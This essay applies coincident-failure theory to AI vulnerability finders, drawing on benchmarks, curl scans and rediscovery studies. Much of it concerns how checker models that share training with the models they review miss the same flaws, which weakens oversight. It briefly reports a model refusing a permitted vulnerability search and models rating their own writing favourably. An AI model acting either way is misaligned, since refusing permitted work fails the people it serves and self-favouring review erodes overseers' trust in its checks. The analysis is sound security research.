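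Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. Robert Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) answered the question in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. They proved that when every firm chooses its own best source of advice, total welfare is at least half of the best possible total. This holds for any number of firms and sources, and no better guarantee is possible.

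The guarantee assumes that, for any two candidates, the advice is more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. It weakens gradually as advice departs from this condition, and if the bias is unlimited, the loss can be too. A vulnerability finder faces a ranking problem much like hiring, because it must decide which of thousands of functions deserve close attention. A blind spot is a systematic error that makes it consistently rank some dangerous functions below harmless ones, which breaks the condition. The full guarantee therefore covers finders that make random errors but not those with blind spots.

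The hiring model may also understate the waste, because its firms take turns and the second knows whom the first has hired. Two companies scanning the same open-source library with the same AI model usually don't coordinate, so the second may pay to rediscover flaws the first has just reported.

### Why two runs miss the same flaws

Engineers encountered correlated failure in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Some designers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority decides the output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together on one input in a million.

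*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why versions of a program written by separate teams would probably not fail independently, even if the teams never spoke to each other. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to methods of finding faults, the case relevant to AI systems that look for vulnerabilities.

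Let t(x) be the probability that one run of a finder misses flaw x. This probability is near 0 for easy flaws and near 1 for very hard ones. The finder's miss rate is the average of t over all flaws, written E[t].

Now run the finder a second time, with new random choices. For any particular flaw x, the two runs are independent, so the probability that both miss it is t(x) × t(x). Averaging over all the flaws gives

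P(both runs miss) = E[t²]

The variance of t measures how much the flaws differ in difficulty. By definition, Var(t) = E[t²] − (E[t])². Moving one term across gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the runs were independent, gives only (E[t])². The true figure is higher by the variance of t, which is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find. That is unlikely for any real finder, so two runs of the same finder will leave more flaws than independence predicts.

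Two runs can be independent for every single flaw and still be correlated overall, because some flaws are harder to find than others. If the first run misses a flaw picked at random, that flaw is probably one of the harder ones, so the second run is more likely than usual to miss it too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26.

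The gap can be much larger. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on one input in 5,000. Five versions would be enough to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion if the programs failed independently, but in this case it would take seventeen.

Searching for flaws tolerates individual failures better than majority voting does, because a search misses a flaw only when every run misses it. A vote goes wrong whenever most of the versions are wrong, so adding versions does not help on an input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong.

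### A thousand flaws

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws. A finder misses each of 900 ordinary flaws with probability 0.12 and each of 100 hard ones with probability 0.92. One run misses 108 ordinary flaws and 92 hard ones on average, or 200 in all, so the miss rate is 20%.

Five runs leave almost none of the 900 ordinary flaws (900 × 0.12⁵) but about 66 of the 100 hard ones (100 × 0.92⁵). If misses were independent, each further run would leave one-fifth of the remaining flaws. Five runs would then leave about 0.3 flaws (1,000 × 0.2⁵), and the developer could reasonably expect the program to be clean.

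| Runs | Left if misses were independent | Actually left | New flaws found by the latest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 40 | 97.6 | 102.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 79.4 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 71.8 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 65.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 1.6 |

Two-thirds of the hard flaws remain after five runs. The developer sees only the last column, where new findings drop from 800 to about 6, so the search looks nearly finished.

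A cleverer developer might compare the first two runs, as biologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and catching again. Each run finds 800 flaws, and about 698 of them are the same. If the runs were independent, that overlap would imply 800 × 800 / 698, or about 917 flaws in total. The two runs together have found 902, so the developer would conclude that about 15 are left, when the true number is 98. The method fails because it assumes that hard flaws are as easy to find as the others.

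A better model may not help either. Suppose the provider improves its model so that it misses ordinary flaws with probability 0.01 instead of 0.12, but is no better at finding the hard ones. The miss rate falls from 20% to about 10%, and the provider can report a much better benchmark score. But after five runs the program still has 66 flaws, because the old model would also have found nearly all the ordinary ones by then.

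### Why more runs can't remove a blind spot

Each run has an 8% chance of finding any one of the hard flaws in this example, so they are not quite a blind spot. A developer with enough money could eventually clear them, though it would take 56 runs to get the expected number remaining below one, rather than the five predicted under independence. If a run missed each hard flaw with probability 0.999, about 95 of the 100 would remain after 56 runs, and if that probability were 1, all 100 would remain after any number of runs.

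If t is the probability that one run misses a given flaw, n runs miss a share E[tⁿ] of the flaws. As n grows, tⁿ shrinks towards zero for every flaw the finder has some chance of finding and stays at 1 for the rest. The missed share therefore falls towards the share of flaws with t = 1, which are the finder's blind spot.

A model can miss the same flaw in every run because only some things change between runs. The model may open different files first, follow different leads or build different test inputs, but its trained parameters stay the same, and so does the harness unless someone changes it. If the harness runs programs only on Linux, no run can trigger a crash that happens only on Windows. If nothing in the model's training led it to treat a certain code pattern as dangerous, it can read the faulty line in every run without flagging it.

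Changing the instructions or the harness between runs alters t and may let the model find some flaws it could not otherwise find. Telling the model what earlier runs found and asking for something else can do the same. Both methods make the finder slightly different, and how much they help depends on the size of that difference.

The same arithmetic applies when different customers do the runs. If five companies each scan a shared library once with the same model and similar harnesses, that is roughly equivalent to one company scanning it five times. Scans by a thousand customers would all have the same blind spot, even though that many customers might make the provider look thoroughly tested.

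Counting flaws also doesn't measure safety. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method could be very good at finding small faults but poor at finding the large ones that cause most failures. In security, how much a flaw matters depends instead on whether an attacker can find and use it, so the 66 remaining flaws could be harmless or catastrophic.

### Twenty-seven programs

Eckhardt and Lee had little data to test their theory. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the classic test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students to separately write the same program, part of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen. Each version had to pass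 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment. The tests were different for each version so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a trusted reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

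Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

All the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university doesn't explain them. One fault arose when students used the angle between three points to check whether they lie on a straight line. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. One of these programs failed 37 times because of it, and on every one of those inputs another program with the same fault failed too.

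Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students wrote programs that assumed comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of the programs failed on the same input only eight times. The overlap depended on how the rest of each program worked.

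The experiment was limited to one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and also found many joint failures. Both experiments measured mistakes in writing code, which is a different task from searching code for flaws. Still, the two are plausibly linked, since a reviewer who forgets that an angle can be 180 degrees will probably approve a program that fails to handle that case.

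Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, despite correlated failures, but no agreement on how much more. Engineers could no longer assume that versions fail independently, and the degree of dependence was hard to measure.

### Two different finders

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). For finders, let a(x) be the probability that finder A misses flaw x, and b(x) the probability that finder B misses it. If the finders work independently on each flaw, then

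P(both miss) = E[a × b] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), replaces the variance. It is positive if the same flaws tend to be hard for both A and B, and zero if one finder's difficulties are unrelated to the other's. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, when the flaws that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two finders can then do better together than independence predicts.

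After finder A has searched the program with 1,000 flaws once, the developer can pay for one more search and has three options, each with a miss rate of 20%.

| Second search | Covariance | Flaws that both searches miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finder A again | 0.0576 | 97.6 |
| A finder that misses every flaw with probability 0.20 | 0 | 40.0 |
| A finder that misses A's hard flaws with probability 0.12 and the others with probability 0.209 | −0.0064 | 33.6 |

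These options would look identical on a benchmark that reported only the miss rate. After five runs of A, even a poor finder can be more useful than another run of A. A sixth run would reduce the remaining flaws from 66 to 61, while a finder that missed half of all flaws, independently of which ones A tends to miss, would reduce them to 33.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that negative covariance was unlikely for separately written programs but more plausible for methods of finding faults, because methods can target different types of fault. It is less clear whether this applies to two AI models from different companies. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that using models from different vendors doesn't ensure independence, because the vendors may have trained them on much of the same public code. Both models could then overlook a pattern that is common in that code,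 which would make their covariance positive.

Ghanem applies the same formula to a model that writes code and a model that checks it. Let b(x) now be the probability that the first model makes a certain mistake in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the second misses it. The overall probability that the mistake is made and missed is E[b] × E[t] plus the covariance of b and t. If the two models learned from the same examples, the checker may tend to accept the mistakes the first model tends to make. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means the two models tend to fail together.

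Most buyers have no such figure, so they compare miss rates. Suppose two companies each scan a shared library with those 1,000 flaws and report everything they find. Finder A misses 20% of the flaws. Finder D misses 25%, but is equally likely to miss each one. A company that compares miss rates will choose A. If both companies do so, 98 flaws remain in the library, compared with 50 if one of them chooses D.

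## Whether AI models miss the same vulnerabilities

To find out whether two AI models miss the same vulnerabilities, a tester needs a list of known flaws that neither model helped compile. The tester runs both models on the code containing those flaws, then checks whether both miss the same flaws more often than they would if they failed independently.

Good lists of flaws to test models against are rare, because nobody knows all the flaws in a real program and a model's training data may include the published ones. Most comparisons therefore count the flaws that models find, which is weaker evidence about what they miss.

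### Duplicate reports

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained in 2026 that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes him blaming "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list…* explains that the list is private, so people who report a flaw can't see that someone else has already reported it.

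Two people can find mostly the same flaws and still miss different ones. Suppose a program has 900 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and A and B each find all the easy ones and half the hard ones.

| Hard flaws that B finds | Found by both | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| The same 50 as A | 950 | 50 |
| A random 50 | 925 | 25 |
| The 50 that A missed | 900 | 0 |

Whichever row is true, about 95% or more of B's reports repeat A's, so the maintainers would be overwhelmed with duplicates. But the number of flaws left in the program ranges from 50 to none across the rows.

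The same problem limits a comparison by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and ran other leading models in the same harness. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Grant Bourzikas, 2026) reports that the other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but mostly fell behind at combining several small bugs into a working attack. It gives no counts, and even a large overlap would be compatible with any row of the table.

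### Twenty-four finders on one program

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring whether models miss the same vulnerabilities. It tested 24 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it, and each combination searched the same program twice. The program passes requests between applications and AI models. Its flaws weren't public, so the models were less likely to have memorised them, but its code was public and may have been in their training data.

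All 24 used an open-source harness called DeepSec. It uses simple pattern matching to pick out suspicious files, then has the model examine them and recheck its own findings in a fresh session. A model from a different family then reviewed each new finding, and the researchers tried to confirm it with a working attack.

The 24 finders found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best finder, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) in its two runs, so a company that used only GLM-5.3 would have missed the other 105. Thirty-eight of the flaws (14%) were each found by only one finder. Galea Curmi and Wilde are clearly right to conclude that the models complement one another.

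But the 38 flaws found by only one finder are also evidence that the finders tended to miss the same flaws. An average run found about 70 of the 265 flaws. Based on the published counts, if the 24 finders had missed flaws independently, each at the rate of its own average run, about one flaw would have had a single discoverer. With two runs each, the expected number is even lower. Evidently, largely the same flaws were hard to find for all the finders, and largely the same ones were easy.

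All 24 also missed 65 of the study's 841 confirmed findings in the 48 main runs. These counts include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and the study doesn't say how many of the 65 were security flaws. The 65 probably came from the study's other experiment, which gave four of the models different prompts and more information about the code. The main runs, which used many of the best available models, therefore missed about 8% of what the researchers confirmed, and the true share must be higher unless the researchers found everything.

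This evidence comes from one program, written in one language. The 24 finders also used five kinds of agent software, so the differences between them aren't due only to the models.

### Flaws that every model missed

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw that looks like a true blind spot. The study tested six models on the code of four WordPress plugins (add-ons for the website software), each with one known flaw, using five prompts and repeating everything three times. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of its attempts, and the other models found it in 35% to 48%.

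None of the six models found the flaw in a plugin called Responsive Lightbox in 90 attempts, even though the prompt named the type of flaw in 36 of them. The flaw lets a visitor post a comment containing code that runs in other people's browsers. The plugin neutralises (or "escapes") the dangerous characters, but it then rewrites the result with a pattern-matching rule, which can let the attacker's code back in. Logs show that the models that reached this line noticed the escaping and concluded that the code was safe.

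The attack works only if the site's owner has turned on an optional setting, so some models may have skipped the code. Still, the logs show several models making the same wrong inference, and more runs didn't correct it. Somebody had found the flaw, though, and published a working attack in September 2025.

On two of the other plugins, the models complemented one another. The closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better on a flaw in the popup-builder plugin, while the self-hosted models did better on one in W3 Total Cache. A user with one model of each kind would have done better than their separate scores suggest. But the test covered only four flaws, too few to show which pattern is more common.

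The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, offers a larger set. In the 2025 final, fully automatic systems searched open-source programs for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. Ghanem reports that together they found 54, or 86%, which means every finalist missed the other nine. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They combined language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers, so the conventional tools missed those nine planted flaws too. But the contest limited time and money, and a longer search might have found some of them.

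*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three other models on six flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found or very probably found. The models received the file that contained each flaw, and each model had three tries.

| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | Claude | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, remote file sharing | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, JPEG-XS video | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
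| FFmpeg, MPEG-TS video | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, H.264 video | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, network connections | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Linux, locking | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-5.5 also found the MPEG-TS flaw once while looking for the JPEG-XS flaw in the same file, which leaves three of the six flaws that none of the three models found. Claude's only success was on the flaw that GPT-5.5 found every time. The models usually settled early on other suspicious code in the file and argued that it was the flaw. Almost every attempt in Semgrep's April test had also missed the OpenBSD flaw.

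These results make the models look more alike than they probably are. David and Gervais chose flaws that Mythos had already found, so the sample contains none that GPT-5.5 can find and Mythos can't. Anthropic had advertised several of the flaws as especially hard. Mythos had also found the flaws that all three tested models missed, so those misses weren't universal. Two of the tested models were old. Kimi K2 was a July 2025 version, and the results table lists Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier in the methods belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

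In *Will It Mythos?*, a post on the blog *I've done some things*, the blogger ran a similar test on nine flaws that Mythos had found, giving each model one attempt per flaw. Five models from five companies tied at four out of nine, according to a reader's comment in the post's Hacker News thread. If all five models found the same four flaws, they jointly missed the other five. If their finds overlapped as little as possible, they jointly missed none. If their misses were independent, they would jointly miss about half a flaw on average. The scores alone don't show how much the models' misses overlapped.

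The blogger's test also could not reveal the deepest blind spots, because it included only flaws that Claude Opus could recognise when told exactly where to look and what was wrong. This excluded any flaw that Opus would have misjudged even with that help, as the models misjudged the line in Responsive Lightbox.

An older test suggests that models share limits. *QuiLL* (2025) compared models on published vulnerabilities and counted an answer only if the reasoning was also right. Nearly all the models correctly explained certain flaws, and no model correctly explained several others. The weaker models mostly succeeded on flaws that the stronger models also explained, so using one alongside a stronger model would have added little. Newer results are more mixed. In Semgrep's August test, most of the other models found more flaws than Mythos, the best-known vulnerability finder, so Mythos cannot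 have found everything they did.

### The same model again, and its relatives

Runs of the same model should share the most misses. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running five versions and settings of Claude five times each on ten small web applications. It compared the results with 44 findings from a conventional scanner made by the researchers' employer, Snyk.

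Claude Opus 4.6 missed every scanner finding in four of seventeen categories, including insecure transport (sending data without encryption), in all five of its runs. Raising its reasoning effort from medium to high didn't help it find any of them. Across the five configurations, 85% of the scanner findings that a configuration matched at least once were matched in all five of its runs, so repeating the runs changed little.

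Related models differed in which flaws they missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 80% of the insecure-transport flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 found none of those, but it found every flaw that let a hostile website make a logged-in user's browser send unwanted requests. All five configurations found only about half of the path-traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. In the largest application, Opus 4.6 typically reported a few examples of a repeated mistake but not the rest.

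The study used the findings of Snyk's scanner as its answer key, so a "miss" means a disagreement with a product that Snyk sells. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe one likely flaw that all 25 model runs reported and the scanner had overlooked. The study is therefore better evidence that a model's misses are consistent than that the missed flaws are real.

### Successive scans of curl

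Joint misses also appear when a new finder searches code that others have already searched. If the new finder reports many flaws that were present during the earlier searches, the earlier finders all missed them.

The developers of curl have scanned its code with several AI tools. The hundreds of fixes made before the Mythos scan came mainly from tools by AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, according to Daniel Stenberg's blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were published as vulnerabilities. Mythos then found only one more vulnerability, of low severity, and about twenty bugs that were not vulnerabilities.

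The Mythos scan alone could mean that curl was nearly free of flaws or that Mythos missed the same ones as the earlier tools. Later finds support the second explanation. Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, says his company searched curl after Mythos did and obtained six new CVEs for flaws that Mythos had missed. Fort has an obvious interest in the comparison, but CVEs are public records, and they show that a scan by a leading model can leave flaws that another finder detects soon afterwards.

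Six flaws are too few to estimate how correlated the tools were. AISLE's first scans had missed those six as well, so its later success may have come from changes to its own tool. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also notes that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks reported large gains from Mythos. Mozilla had already worked with Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox, so its gains suggest that a stronger model from the same company can find many flaws its predecessor missed.

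AI tools found familiar types of vulnerabilities in both projects. Stenberg has never seen one report a new kind of vulnerability in curl, only new examples of known kinds. Mozilla's experience with Mythos was similar, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. If important flaws of an unknown kind exist, AI models may well all be missing them, but most human researchers would be missing them too.

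### Errors on other tasks

Researchers have much more data on whether models make the same mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

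Models from the same company agreed more, as did models built on the same architecture. After allowing for those factors, two accurate models still agreed on their errors more than two inaccurate ones did. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and includes the probability each model assigned to each answer. If vulnerability finding works the same way, the best models will tend to be the most alike in what they miss, and buying the two best will give less variety than buying the best and a weaker one.

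It's unclear whether vulnerability finding works the same way. Kim and colleagues' main figure is how often two models gave the same answer on questions both got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both models are wrong on the same question, which is what matters for a vulnerability search. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

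A forecasting study has a related problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probabilities of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. But two forecasters who both give every event a 50% chance will have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors depend only on which events happen. The figure therefore overstates how far the models share flaws in forecasting.

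Ron and colleagues had five coding agents, using 23 models between them, write Knight and Leveson's anti-missile program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry tests. They ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents wrote programs that calculated the circle passing through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than necessary, so these programs wrongly rejected points that fit. In 121 pairs of programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs were from different agents. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed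 the entry tests ever failed. Changing the agent helped only if the new one didn't make the common mistake.

Ron and colleagues also let programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this apparent benefit of diversity came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. If two of the three programs made the circle mistake, the group could still fail on as many as 419 inputs.

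Nogueira and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 224 programming problems and twelve models. According to Ghanem, combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

Models also overlap in which vulnerabilities they can patch. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws. If any model patched a flaw, several usually did, and only two flaws were patched by just one model.

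Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. both found that programs from different models failed together more often than they would by chance, and that combining the programs still helped. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results on vulnerability finding fit that pattern. The size of the effect probably differs between tasks, and it varies a lot even between groups of models on the same task.

### Why models might share blind spots

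Some flaws are hard for anyone to find, human or machine, so two models would both tend to miss them even if they had nothing else in common. Attackers will struggle to find those flaws too. Flaws that are hard for AI models in particular are more worrying, and researchers have proposed several reasons why they might exist.

The large models are all trained on much the same public software. Ghanem cites a study by Tihanyi and colleagues in which nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. If a dangerous pattern appears thousands of times in the ordinary code a model is trained on, the model may both write the pattern itself and miss it in other people's programs.

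The models' shared mistake in Responsive Lightbox fits this explanation. Escaped text is safe in most programs, so a model that learned from those programs would learn to trust escaping. Tal and colleagues saw the opposite error in one of their test applications. All 25 model runs reported a database attack in code that looked like a familiar vulnerability, but the application had no database, only a function that printed the text of the query.

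Companies can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a process called distillation, or start from an existing model's published parameters. The new model may then have some of the same mistakes as well as the same abilities. Buyers often can't tell which model another was built from. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public link between the two. Distillation could explain the match, but so could other things, such as one company reselling the other's model.

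**Similar harnesses.** In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, pattern matching selected about 150 of a larger program's files for the models to examine. All 24 finders would probably miss a flaw in any other file, however much their models differed. Every model also had instructions to read the code without running it, which makes flaws that appear only when the code runs harder to find.

Changing the harness can change what the same model finds. When the researchers added a map of which functions call which, the models found more flaws that spanned several functions and fewer simple ones, such as passwords written to a log. Cloudflare noticed that its models drifted towards types of attack that had already had some success, so its harness sends them back to the areas they covered poorly.

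Mythos Preview once refused to look for vulnerabilities in one of Cloudflare's projects, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, even though the code was the same. For the user, a refusal has the same effect as a miss. If several providers train their models to decline similar requests, the models will leave similar gaps.

**Unfamiliar software.** Schneier argues that models are likely to be weakest on software unlike the code they were trained on, such as the programs in industrial machinery and embedded devices. Manufacturers often keep that code private, and much of it depends on unusual hardware that a harness can't easily imitate. His argument is plausible, but the experiments described here can't settle it because nearly all of them used web applications or well-known open-source programs. If he is right, the blind spot would cover whole categories of product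 rather than scattered lines of code.

The explanations aren't mutually exclusive, and one experiment can rarely separate them, but they have different consequences for a company that wants a second opinion. A model from another provider may have learned from the same public code, and if the company runs it in the same harness, it will search only the files that the harness selects.

### When one model writes the code and checks it

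Ghanem is concerned with companies that use one family of models to write, review and test software. If those models tend to make a certain mistake because they treat it as normal, they may also treat it as normal when they review the code. Two companies could have the same problem if one writes the software and the other inspects it with the same model.

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ, divides the checker's miss rate on the writing model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. Suppose a model writes software that contains 100 flaws, and the checker misses 40 of them, or 40%. The checker also misses 40 of 200 flaws from other sources, or 20%. ρ is then 2, meaning the checker is twice as likely to miss the writing model's flaws as flaws from other sources.

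To measure ρ, testers need to know about every flaw in the sample, including the ones the checker missed. Ghanem recommends calculating ρ separately for each type of flaw, because a checker could be independent of the writer on memory errors but not on mistakes in access rules. He also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes, and keeping the test set secret so nobody can tune a model to it.

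A high ratio may reflect the difficulty of the flaws rather than shared training. A good model avoids easy mistakes, so the ones it does make may be unusually subtle, and any checker might miss more of them. A second checker unrelated to the writer would help separate the two explanations. If it also missed 20% of the outside flaws and 36% of the writer's, a ratio of 1.8, the difficulty of the flaws would explain most of the excess. If its ratio were close to 1, shared training would be the more likely cause.

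Ghanem doesn't report any measurements of ρ. He hypothesises that models from the same family will fail together at writing, defending and testing, and says this would be refuted if their ratios were no different from 1. Some indirect support comes from research he cites, which shows that models recognise their own writing and rate it more highly than people do.

Self-checking also led models to discard real findings in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study. The models discarded 455 that they hadn't recorded elsewhere, about a tenth of all the real findings they had made. The study doesn't show whether a different model would have kept more of them.

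## Which missed vulnerabilities attackers can use

A flaw that every defender misses does no damage until an attacker finds it. The WordPress flaw that six models missed in 90 attempts was dangerous because somebody had found it another way and published a working attack.

### The exposed set

For a flaw x, let d(x) be the probability that the defenders miss it and a(x) the probability that an attacker finds it while people still use the software. The flaw is exposed if both happen. If the two searches are independent for any given flaw, the expected number of exposed flaws is

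X = Σ d(x) × a(x)

The program in the earlier example has 1,000 flaws, 100 of which are hard for the model to find. The defenders run the model five times and patch everything it reports, which leaves about 66 flaws, nearly all of them hard. An attacker who rents the same model and runs it once has a 0.08 probability of finding each remaining hard flaw, and finds about 5 flaws in all. Another attacker, using a different method that finds any flaw with probability 0.8, however hard it is for the model, finds about 53.

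On the unpatched program, both attackers would have found about 800 flaws. They differ only because the defenders have already removed the flaws that the first attacker is good at finding. With N flaws in total, the sum can be written as

X = N × (E[d] × E[a] + Cov(d, a))

The first term is the same for both attackers, 1,000 × 0.066 × 0.8, or about 53. The covariance is zero for the second attacker. For the first it is about −0.047, because this attacker and the defenders tend to miss the same flaws, and that lowers the total by about 47.

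| Attacker | Flaws found in the unpatched program | Flaws found among the 66 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, 1 run | 800 | 5 |
| Same model, 5 runs | 934 | 22 |
| Same model, 20 runs | 981 | 53 |
| Different method, finds any flaw with probability 0.8 | 800 | 53 |
| Different method, finds any flaw with probability 0.1 | 100 | 7 |

Defenders' tools therefore protect them against attackers who use the same tools, and the main danger comes from attackers who search differently. An attacker whose different method finds only one flaw in ten still finds slightly more flaws in the patched program than a single run of the defenders' own model does.

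The protection depends on the attacker's budget, though, because an attacker who can afford twenty runs of the same model does as well as the one with the different method. Extra runs would not help with a true blind spot, meaning flaws the model could never find. If the 100 hard flaws were of this kind, all of them would survive the defenders' search. An attacker with the same model would find none of them, while the one with the different method would find 80.

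An attacker may also need only one flaw to break in. In a program with this many, a single run of the same model has a more than 99.5% chance of finding at least one, so the defenders are in trouble whichever method the attacker uses. The method matters more when few flaws are left. If the program had only two flaws, both hard to find, the same-model attacker would have a 10% chance of finding at least one that the defenders' five runs missed, and the other attacker would have a 78% chance.

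### Two measurements of rediscovery

The numbers above are invented. Real values of a(x) are hard to get because attackers rarely publish what they know, so researchers have measured a related quantity, the rate at which one party independently finds a flaw that another already knows about.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, got access to a private group's store of zero-days in 2017. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon gives the group the pseudonym BUSBY and treats it as a stand-in for a nation-state. The data covered 207 exploits and their flaws from 2002 to 2016, in products from 64 vendors. Of the exploits, 55 were for Microsoft products and 39 were for Linux. Ablon and Bogart divided the period into equal windows and checked what share of the flaws BUSBY held had become public by the end of each one. The median was 5.7% for one-year windows and 0.87%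 for 90-day windows. Over the full fourteen years, the share was 40%. Flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used the public bug records of software projects and an internal Google database. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, and almost all the flaws it included were of high or critical severity.

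| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low. Once a patch is out, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so later rediscoveries go uncounted. Records are also incomplete. Two parties found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one of them. The first version of the paper also had errors in the other direction. It counted some duplicates that Google's own testing system had filed automatically, and the corrections lowered the rates for both Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

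The gap between the studies is widest over short periods. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with 0.87% in RAND's study. Herr and colleagues argue that the rate can't be that low. They point out that only about 127 of RAND's flaws had accurate dates, roughly nine a year, and that outsiders can't check the data.

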